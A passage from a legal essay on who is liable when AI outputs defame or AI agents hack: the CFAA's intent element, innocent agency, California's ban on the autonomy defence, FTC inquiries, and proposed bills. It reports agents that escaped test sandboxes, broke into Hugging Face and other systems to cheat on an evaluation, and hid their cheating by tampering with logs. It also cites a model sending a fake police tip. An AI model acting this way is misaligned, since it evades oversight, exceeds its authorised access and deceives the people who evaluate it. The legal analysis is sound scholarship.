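The AI cases support the charge less clearly. In Munich, Google denied that it was speaking, but the judgment's account of its arguments includes no appeal to free speech. The judges raised the subject because German law requires them to weigh it. Character Technologies did seek free-speech protection while resisting liability. OpenAI won in Georgia under ordinary defamation rules that would also have protected a careful newspaper.

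The companies can also answer, with good reason, that free speech belongs to listeners as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda posted from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) makes a similar case for AI. If a government banned chatbots from criticising it, readers would lose something, whether or not a chatbot has convictions. Protection also does not always come with an author's duties. Booksellers have First Amendment rights, and the Supreme Court held in 1959 that a state may not punish them for obscene books whose contents they do not know.

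This answer clears the companies of inconsistency, but it does not justify immunity. Readers have no interest in receiving a false accusation against a publisher, and the publisher is not one of the listeners. The First Amendment fully protects newspapers, yet they still pay damages for defamation. Listeners' rights matter most where fear of liability would suppress true and useful answers, such as TCI Law's warning about a fraudulent email. That is a reason to make claimants prove carelessness before they recover damages.

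The argument also shows a weakness in the Munich ruling. The court gave the AI-written opinion less weight because no one held it, but did not consider what value it might have for readers. The German constitution protects people's freedom to inform themselves in the same article as their freedom to speak, so a later court could consider that value and still hold Google responsible for the text.

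### The courier's letter in Germany and the United States

In Germany, the courier company could not present itself as a neutral intermediary, because it sent the letter in its own name to a customer it had chosen and no outside source contained the claim about insolvency. The Munich judges attributed the AI Overviews to Google because it had put the AI into service and controlled the algorithms. In the courier case, the first reason applies to the courier company and the second to the developer. The Hamm decision supports attributing the letter to the courier company. The cosmetic treatment company in that case had not built its chatbot either, but it was held responsible because it used the chatbot and could set its limits.

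The rival would get an injunction easily. Insolvency is a matter of fact, the claim is plainly damaging, and the courier company would have to prove it true. But an injunction would not replace the lost $200,000. Section 824 of the German Civil Code grants compensation for false statements that endanger a business's credit, if whoever made them knew or should have known they were false. Unfair competition law also requires intent or negligence before a competitor can recover damages. The Hamm judges' second line of reasoning would help the rival. A company that orders an agent to win customers back should expect it to write about the competitor, just as the cosmetic treatment company should have expected questions about qualifications.

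In the United States, the rival would sue for defamation, which compensates financial loss and so avoids the bar that could defeat an ordinary negligence claim. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm had filed for bankruptcy, because a teenage employee had confused the firm with one of its former workers. The Supreme Court let the firm keep damages of $350,000 without proof that the agency had known of the error or been reckless, because the report did not concern a public matter. This precedent would help the rival because the letter to the courier's customer was just as private.

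The courier company might invoke Section 230, arguing that the developer is the other "information content provider" because its model supplied the sentence. But the company set the agent's goal and sent the result as its own letter, so a court could easily find that it helped develop the content. The First Amendment would not help much either, since it gives little protection to false claims made to win business.

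*Walters* would help the company only on the question of fault, because the customer had no warning and no document to check the letter against, and the rival can prove its loss. The company would argue that using a system that sometimes makes mistakes is not careless in itself. The rival would reply that OpenAI gave warnings to a user who had chosen to ask a question, while the courier company sent claims it had not read about a competitor to someone who had asked for nothing. A jury would probably side with the rival. If the company had checked its letters sensibly and this one had still slipped through, the rival would probably recover no money in either country, even though the letter counted as the company's own statement.

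## Intent: AI agents that enter computer systems without permission

Besides sending the false letter, the courier company's agent broke into the rival's booking system. A court can treat a letter as the company's own statement without finding that anyone there meant to lie. It is harder to hold the company responsible for the break-in, because most hacking laws punish only a person who meant to get in. In 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems although nobody had told them to, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a crime.

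### What the agents did

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the company had relaxed the models' usual safeguards and put them in a *sandbox*, a closed test environment connected to the outside only through one piece of third-party software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source some days later.

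The models were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports later testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. He said that the agents also spent days hiding their cheating, partly by trying to interfere with logs.

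OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the records of its own security tests. It found that several Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some of the test environments online.

The last intrusion to come to light had happened earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) describes the portal as largely non-sensitive, and the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI discovered the intrusion around 11 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency in charge, until 10 September. It told Information Age that its models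 had taken "actions we did not intend". Though rather weak as an apology, this is a good legal position, because the main US hacking statute makes intention part of the offence.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986. Under its broadest offence, section 1030(a)(2), a prosecutor must prove that:

1. a person
2. accessed a protected computer
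3. without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation they had,
4. and obtained information from it,
5. having accessed it intentionally.

The first four elements are fairly easy to establish in the Hugging Face case. The Act counts companies as persons, and "protected computer" in practice covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Mishcon de Reya notes that, on OpenAI's own account, the models used compromised credentials and exploited vulnerabilities, which was clearly unauthorised. The models also retrieved information.

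Courts have treated releasing software as enough for the act of access, so OpenAI can "access" a computer even if no employee types the commands. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction and treated the program's entry into each machine as his own. This reasoning is close to the argument from control.

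The fifth element, intent, is different. In the present version of the Act, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" because it did not want to criminalise people who open someone else's files by accident. Consistent with that choice, the court in *Morris* held that only the access had to be intentional, not the damage. Morris had not meant to crash anything, but he had designed his program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, knew that their models could do damage but had no plan for them to enter Hugging Face.

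Cohen and colleagues, who are white-collar defence lawyers, are more optimistic about the prosecution's chances. They point to section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers anyone who "recklessly causes damage", and argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside could be reckless. But the same subsection applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so the entry must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had damaged a car's system. The access in that case was also intentional, because the manufacturer had chosen to send the update to that car.

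### Whose intention could count

The Act applies to persons, and an AI agent is not one. It therefore does not cover the agents themselves, although their conduct looks intentional, since they worked towards getting in, succeeded and covered their tracks. Even Gervais and Nay, who would let courts infer intent from an AI system's conduct for other purposes, do not extend this to criminal law.

The employees who set up the test intended the models to break into practice targets inside the sandbox. That intention was not criminal, because nobody commits a crime by attacking a test system that they own. A prosecutor therefore could not rely on the rule that makes a gunman guilty of murder when he aims at one man and kills another, since that rule only transfers a criminal intention from one victim to another. The company does not supply the missing intention either, because courts normally base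 a company's state of mind on what its people knew and intended.

Justice Department policy makes it even harder to bring a charge. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the policy, which requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

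### Whether a company can claim surprise twice

Others think a prosecution could succeed, at least for later incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth intrusion, he says, it is hard to call the next one anything less than knowing.

This stretches the word "knowing", though it is persuasive as common sense. In criminal law, a person usually knows that a result will follow only if they think it practically certain. A developer starting one agent on one task is aware only of a risk, which makes it reckless. The argument is stronger when a developer runs many agents. If it runs 10,000 and has good reason to think that a few in every thousand will break out, it can be nearly certain that somebody's system will be harmed. Even so, a builder who puts up enough skyscrapers can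 be nearly certain that a worker will die, and courts do not treat the builder as having killed him knowingly. The builder has a useful purpose and takes precautions, so a developer that took no precautions would be in a weaker position.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) divides the cases into three. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the user's intention is enough. If the user gives a broad or vague instruction, a court may ask whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable result. If neither the developer nor the operator could have expected the intrusion, intent is very hard to prove unless there is evidence that someone ignored warnings, switched off safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions.

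For the middle group, the law firm suggests that prosecutors may rely on *wilful blindness*, which lets a court treat a defendant as knowing a fact that they deliberately avoided confirming. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps not to find out. A business that switches off its agent's activity log because of what the log might contain could meet both conditions, while one that never thought to keep a log would meet neither.

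Intent is easiest to establish when someone learns what an agent is doing and lets it continue. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' password-protected accounts, with the customers' consent. Amazon had put up technical barriers and told Perplexity to stop, and it said the access continued. A court granted a preliminary injunction, finding Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims, but by July 2026 the order was on hold pending an appeal. Alston & Bird notes that the judge focused on the continued access after Amazon had withdrawn permission and did not look for a human decision behind each visit. A company that knows what its agent is doing and leaves it running has decided to allow it, which nobody did in the Hugging Face case.

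### Ohm's testimony and the Australian version

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the OpenAI incidents, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's exercise is a good test of whether the conduct was serious. It does not prove that OpenAI is guilty, because replacing the agents with people also adds the intent that the prosecution lacks. But it does show an awkward incentive to use agents. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to improve OpenAI's test results, US courts could convict the company of their crimes even if it had forbidden the break-in. Using agents for the same work gives the company the same benefit without that legal risk.

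Ohm told the senators that victims might already have civil claims in negligence and product liability, and that the law on unfair and deceptive practices might apply too. He saw a place for criminal law, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his warning that proof of intent is a standard written for human perpetrators. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he suggested amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. Victims can already sue under the Act, but only for a violation, so the lack of intention is as much an obstacle for them as for a prosecutor. Ohm also proposed strict liability, limited to serious harm such as death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. This would not have covered Hugging Face, nor would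 it cover a courier's booking system.

In Australia, Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, reached a similar view of the Medicare intrusion. Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit" for the relevant federal offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, because an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold an intention. Hattie says a prosecutor would have to show that whoever deployed the agent had the required intention and knowledge.

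The wording of the Australian offence separates control from intention unusually clearly. A person "causes" unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and running the agent surely does. But the person must also intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors could try to combine the causation rule with the Australian provision on corporate culture, arguing that a company that tolerated break-ins during testing itself had the intention. Nobody seems to have tried this against an AI developer. OpenAI could also argue that aggregate statistics on a portal for researchers were not "restricted".

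Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company", since it could have prevented the intrusion by disconnecting the machine from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University found the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous for models that are "programmed to overcome obstacles". Both criticisms are fair, but Walsh is accusing OpenAI of carelessness, which the offence does not cover. McKay's criticism comes closer to showing intent, because OpenAI chose to build systems that keep going when something blocks them, although it did not choose this particular obstacle.

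The United Kingdom has much the same gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to computers.

### Using an innocent person as an instrument

Criminal lawyers met a version of this problem in an English case of 1840, *R v Michael*. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The boy had no idea what he was doing and could not be guilty of any crime. The judges held that the mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

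Under the doctrine of *innocent agency*, a person who brings about a crime through someone who lacks the necessary understanding or intention counts as the one who committed it. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it directly.

An AI agent naturally fits the role of the innocent instrument, and the doctrine covers a criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank and then says that the agent did it. *Michael* also shows that the plan need not go as expected, since the mother had never thought of using the little boy. But she did want the baby to die. Innocent agency treats one party's act as another's, and the party behind the act must have the guilty mind. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had one, so the doctrine does not apply to them.

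### Judging a program by its programmer

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide how to assess knowledge when a computer program made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 used software that traded on it without human involvement. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of another currency, ether, for when the software could not find enough market data. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices. The exchange then automatically closed some other customers' positions by buying B2C2's ether for them at the fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

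Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. No person at B2C2 had known of the mistake when the trades took place, because machines made them. The judges held, by four to one, that what mattered was the programmer's knowledge. They asked whether he had written the fallback price expecting that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and had meant to profit from such a mistake. He had not, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

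The majority relied on B2C2's software being *deterministic*, meaning it always did the same thing with the same input. Its programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to enter Hugging Face, and different people may have trained the models, written the test and started the agents. A court that examined what each of them intended would probably find no intention to hack an outsider.

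*Quoine* transfers better on the timing of knowledge. The majority focused mainly on what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, but it allowed that his knowledge might change at any time before the contracts came into being. For an agent that runs for days, the equivalent question would be what its operators learned while it was running. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a lawsuit now alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. If someone at the company knew that the agents had escaped and let them continue, *Quoine* would help the claimant. OpenAI disputes the suit, and whether anyone knew will depend on who read which logs and when.

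### Objective standards in place of intention

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions and that the law should judge their use by *objective standards*, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. The people and companies that design and deploy the programs would remain responsible. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one, which is the advantage that Ohm's exercise exposes.

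Another approach they consider is to presume that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does. A legislature could adopt that rule for civil cases, but in a US criminal trial it would meet a constitutional obstacle. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held this instruction unconstitutional because it could relieve the prosecution of proving intent. A prosecutor could still ask a jury to infer intent from the evidence, but the judge could not require the jury to do so.

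A purely objective hacking offence would also cover too much. Programs that index the web sometimes open pages that their owners forgot to protect, and an engineer who carelessly lets this happen is much less culpable than a burglar. Ayres and Balkin write mainly about civil matters such as defamation and copyright, where the worst outcome is having to pay money. Their principle is convincing in those cases, but applying it to crimes requires either a more serious fault than ordinary carelessness or a penalty short of prison.

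### Lawsuits, a bill and a taskforce

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion on 29 September 2026, suing OpenAI in San Francisco under state law. It seeks no damages, only a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST also cites a California law that prevents defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

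California's wording suits LASST better than the CFAA's would. "Causes to be accessed" describes what an operator does when it runs an agent, and knowledge is easier to prove than intention. But LASST still has to show that OpenAI knew about the access, and barring the autonomy defence does not prove this knowledge. This is why the allegation about out-of-control agents matters so much. The statute also gives the right to sue to the owners and lessees of the affected computers and data. LASST is neither, so OpenAI may contest whether it can sue.

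California itself followed with a lawsuit on 16 November. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of testing dangerous technology without enough safeguards, and described the hack as one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it. If that is true, the labs all know about the risk and none of them can call it unforeseeable.

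On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known their agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

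An operator would have to know something to be guilty of a crime, whereas a developer could be guilty for what it should have known, which is ordinary negligence. Roll Call, reporting on Hawley's plans before the announcement, described a more balanced version in which developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. That version seems fairer if prison is possible.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. In June the president ordered the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the order cannot change what prosecutors must prove. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. She also reports Gabriel Weil's warning that,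 at present, nobody might be liable for an agent's act that would be a crime if a person did it. If Weil is right, the administration is relying on liability that does not exist in some cases. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would create civil liability by making developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

Australia has not yet decided how to respond. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese assigned a taskforce to consider both law enforcement and new legislation, and said there would "obviously be legal consequences". In late September, Services Australia would not say whether it wanted police involved. National standards for AI, expected in 2027, may require companies to report such intrusions. That requirement would shorten delays like the month between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

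### Recklessness or failure to prevent

Legislators who want a criminal offence have two main models. The first is to punish anyone who recklessly causes an AI agent to enter a system without authorisation.

This approach would separate the 2026 incidents sensibly. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its models' safeguards and left one link to the outside, so a jury could at least consider whether someone had seen the danger. Anthropic's staff apparently believed that their test environments were offline. That mistake may have been careless, but a person who does not see a risk is not reckless about it. The approach's weakness is that it depends on what individuals noticed. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the reasons for every decision about safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be a good defence. But the same document would prove that the company had thought about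 the risk, so some lawyers might prefer not to have one.

The second model is the British offence of *failure to prevent*. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone associated with it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to stop bribery. The prosecution does not have to show that any director knew about the bribe. Parliament later created similar offences for tax evasion and fraud.

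Applied to AI, this offence would make control almost sufficient for liability. The operator would be liable for the intrusion because it ran the agent, unless it proved that it had taken proper precautions. Parliament would have to extend the offence to access that would be criminal if a person had obtained it deliberately. Adding hacking to the existing list would not be enough, because the listed offences still require a guilty person besides the company. OpenAI would then have to defend its sandbox and Anthropic its misconfiguration, which could well be harder to defend.

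Failure to prevent is the better model for companies, because they hold the records, they can pay for precautions, and a fine is the only punishment they can suffer. It would be a poor basis for imprisoning people, since a manager could be convicted over someone else's configuration error. Recklessness is a better standard for individuals because it requires proof of what the person knew. A statute could use both, and whether executives were punished, as Murphy wants, would then depend on what they had been told.

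### The courier agent's intrusion

Suppose the courier company's agent guessed a password, entered the rival's booking system and copied a list of customers. A prosecutor could easily prove the act under the CFAA but would find the intention harder to prove. The employee asked the agent to get a customer back, which puts the case in Alston & Bird's middle group and is very different from knowingly breaking into a system. If nobody noticed the break-in until afterwards, a prosecutor would probably decline the case.

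The result changes if the employee saw the agent enter the system and let it continue because the list looked useful. The employee then intended the access, and US law attributes that intention to the company because the employee was acting for its benefit. The result would also change, though less, if the company had responded to an earlier break-in by restarting the agent with the same permissions. That would be strong evidence of recklessness, but the CFAA does not yet punish recklessness unless the access itself was intentional.

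A failure-to-prevent offence would make the company liable the first time its agent entered a system without permission. The company could have blocked the agent from outside booking systems without losing anything it needed, so it would struggle to prove that its precautions were adequate. The developer would be at greater risk of liability under the Hawley–Murphy bill if it should have known that its model could break into systems and had not restrained the model.

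None of this compensates the rival, because a fine goes to the state. A civil claim under the CFAA requires the same intentional access as a prosecution. Even if the rival could prove it, the Act's definition of loss covers mainly the cost of investigating and repairing the system and revenue lost while it is down, so the customers who left would not count. The older tort of trespass to goods, which US courts have applied to computers, also requires an intentional act. To recover the part of its $200,000 loss that the intrusion caused, the rival needs a civil rule that treats the agent's entry as the operator's regardless of anyone's intent, much as the owner of straying cattle pays for the neighbour's trampled field.

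## Autonomy as a defence: claiming that the AI acted on its own

Suppose the rival has a workable civil claim, for instance because it can show that the courier company was careless about its agent's network access. The company's lawyers might reply that the agent, not the company, broke into the booking system. They might say that nobody could have expected an agent told to win back a customer to do this. Or they might blame the developer for selling a model that breaks into computers.

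A company raises an autonomy defence only when it argues that the agent, and not the company, caused the harm. This treats the agent as a separate actor whose choice replaces the company's conduct as the cause, much as a thief's choice normally means the shop that sold him a crowbar is not liable. Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable is different because it does not depend on treating the agent as a separate actor, and a company could make the same argument about a boiler. Blaming the developer is also different because the company then accepts that a person or company should pay and disputes only which one.

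Lawyers easily confuse these arguments, because "the agent behaved unpredictably" could support any of them. The differences matter most in California, where legislators have banned the autonomy defence but kept the other two.

### California's ban, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as the bill AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with any degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that this definition covers search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models. It excludes a vending machine, which does not infer how to generate its outputs.

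Subdivision (b) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". An earlier text of the bill, published by LegiPlex, covered only those who developed or used the AI. Adding "modified" extended the ban to firms that adapt another company's model. The ban also covers individuals, so the employee who typed the courier's instruction loses the defence, as does the developer. It applies only in civil cases and so does not affect hacking prosecutions.

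Under subdivision (c), defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and can offer evidence of the *comparative fault* of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault means that a jury divides the blame in percentages. The drafting is slightly odd, because defendants must prove affirmative defences, whereas claimants normally have to prove causation and foreseeability. A court is unlikely to conclude that legislators meant to shift that burden to defendants.

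### What the September 2025 amendments added

The bill did not contain subdivision (c) for most of its passage. In May 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted another committee's view that defendants might argue an AI system had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". On that reading, the bill would have banned arguments about foreseeability as well as autonomy.

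TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that this risked creating strict liability. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability and removed only a "theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California. TechNet had the stronger argument, at least on the reading the committee had quoted. A company that cannot dispute foreseeability loses one of its main answers to a negligence claim, however careful it was.

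By June the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) described a narrower bill, which would continue to require claimants to prove every element of their case and let defendants offer evidence in reply. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still feared that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. They said such evidence could be relevant to causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

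On 2 September senators added subdivision (c), which protects evidence on those three subjects. The change was a retreat from what legislators had heard in May, though the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) calls it a clarification. It settled the argument, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records final votes of 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly.

### How much the ban changes

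No court appears to have applied the section by early December 2026, although LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, has invoked it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. The only attempt it cited was Air Canada's, which was made in another country and failed. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the section states what courts would probably have decided anyway.

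Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, gave a more accurate description when it told senators that the bill was "a small step" and would not make any claimant's case easier to prove.

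This is because US negligence law already limits when a later act by someone else can relieve a careless defendant. Courts usually ask whether the act was foreseeable. A garage that leaves a customer's car unlocked with the key inside, for example, is unlikely to escape liability if someone steals it. So even if a court treated the courier's agent as a separate actor, the company would still have to show that the break-in was unforeseeable. Subdivision (c) lets it use nearly all the same evidence to argue this, although its lawyers can no longer claim that the AI acted on its own.

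The ban has more effect on how a jury divides the blame. An AI agent is neither a person nor, on any ordinary reading, an "entity", so jurors should not be able to assign 40% of the fault to it and deduct that from the rival's damages. They can assign a share to the developer, but that may not help the courier company much. The rival's entire $200,000 is economic loss, and California generally makes each defendant at fault liable for all of a claimant's economic loss, dividing only non-economic damages such as those for pain.

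The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also wondered whether owners of rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, as an employer might say of an employee. Morrisons won in the UK Supreme Court with a similar argument. If a Californian court made companies vicariously liable for their AI agents, the ban might well stop them from making this argument, though a judge could also treat the scope of the agent's task as something the claimant must prove.

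A company can also use an agent's autonomy without calling it a defence. Baker Botts notes that the Responsible AI Governance Act, a Texas law that took effect on the same day, focuses on intentional misconduct. Under a rule like that, as under the hacking statutes, a company only has to point out that nobody intended the result, not claim that the agent acted alone.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the tool

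The strongest official attack on the autonomy defence has come from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he criticised humanlike language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for results they had caused, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does, Ferguson said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

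The comparison with a hammer works best when the tool does what its user asked. Nobody told OpenAI's models to enter Hugging Face, whereas a hammer does not act on its own. Ferguson partly addressed this problem by focusing on the instructions. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that he suggested developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests lead to real hacks. This treats the decision to run the test as the relevant human act, which is close to the argument from control.

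Ferguson has not always favoured holding AI companies responsible. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool went beyond the agency's powers. The FTC cancelled the order at the end of 2025, when he was chairman. The two positions are compatible, since Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own models. But if responsibility falls on whoever uses the tool, the courier company is much more exposed to liability than the developer.

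On 30 September a senior FTC official described an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Milwaukee Sun calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The FTC planned to issue formal demands for information and to compel testimony, including from METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used to investigate their incidents. Zweifel-Keegan says the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls, the handling of consumer data and agents that left their test environments.

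The FTC can act against "unfair" practices without proving intent, the requirement that protects the companies under the hacking statutes. It must instead show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, which may be difficult when the victim is a technology company and the agents took test answers. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that businesses will in effect have to log who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. Those logs might help the courier's rival in its own lawsuit, though it would have to sue under another law because private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act.

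The White House's new Super Intelligence Force took a similar tone on 9 October, when it told developers to disclose incidents at once and repair any harm. Anthropic had revealed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, quotes the group's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", though the group did not specify the consequences. Rejecting the autonomy defence still leaves open whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct those models to do. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, whom Eastland also quotes, calls both questions unsettled.

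### The presumption Europe abandoned

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would still have let defendants argue that the AI acted on its own, but it would have made that argument harder to win by changing what the claimant had to prove.

Suppose the courier company released its agent without the testing that the law required of it. The company might admit this and still say that the lie came from somewhere inside the model, and that testing would have made no difference. The rival could hardly prove otherwise, because nobody can easily reconstruct what a tested and corrected agent would have written. Under the proposal, a court could presume that the company's fault had caused the AI's output once the claimant had shown three things:

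1. The defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
3. The output had caused the damage.

The defendant could then try to rebut the presumption. For systems that the EU does not class as high-risk, probably including an agent that writes sales letters, the presumption would apply only if the court also found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. For high-risk systems, courts could order companies to disclose evidence, and could presume a breach of duty if they refused.

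The Commission's proposal would have helped claimants more than California's ban does, because it addressed the point where an AI's autonomy actually makes a case harder. But the courier's rival would still have had to prove carelessness. The Commission withdrew the proposal, saying that it foresaw no agreement on it. The rival cannot use the similar presumptions in the EU's rules on defective products, so it would depend on national rules of proof.

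### Making developers pay for what nobody intended

Some members of the US Congress want to make developers liable on the same facts that the autonomy defence relies on. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer that argued that it never meant its model to enter someone's computer would be confirming part of the claimant's case.

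Liability to victims is a small part of the draft federal bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention claims by third parties. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count the draft among three serious bills on the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. California's ban could therefore remain in force if the draft became law.

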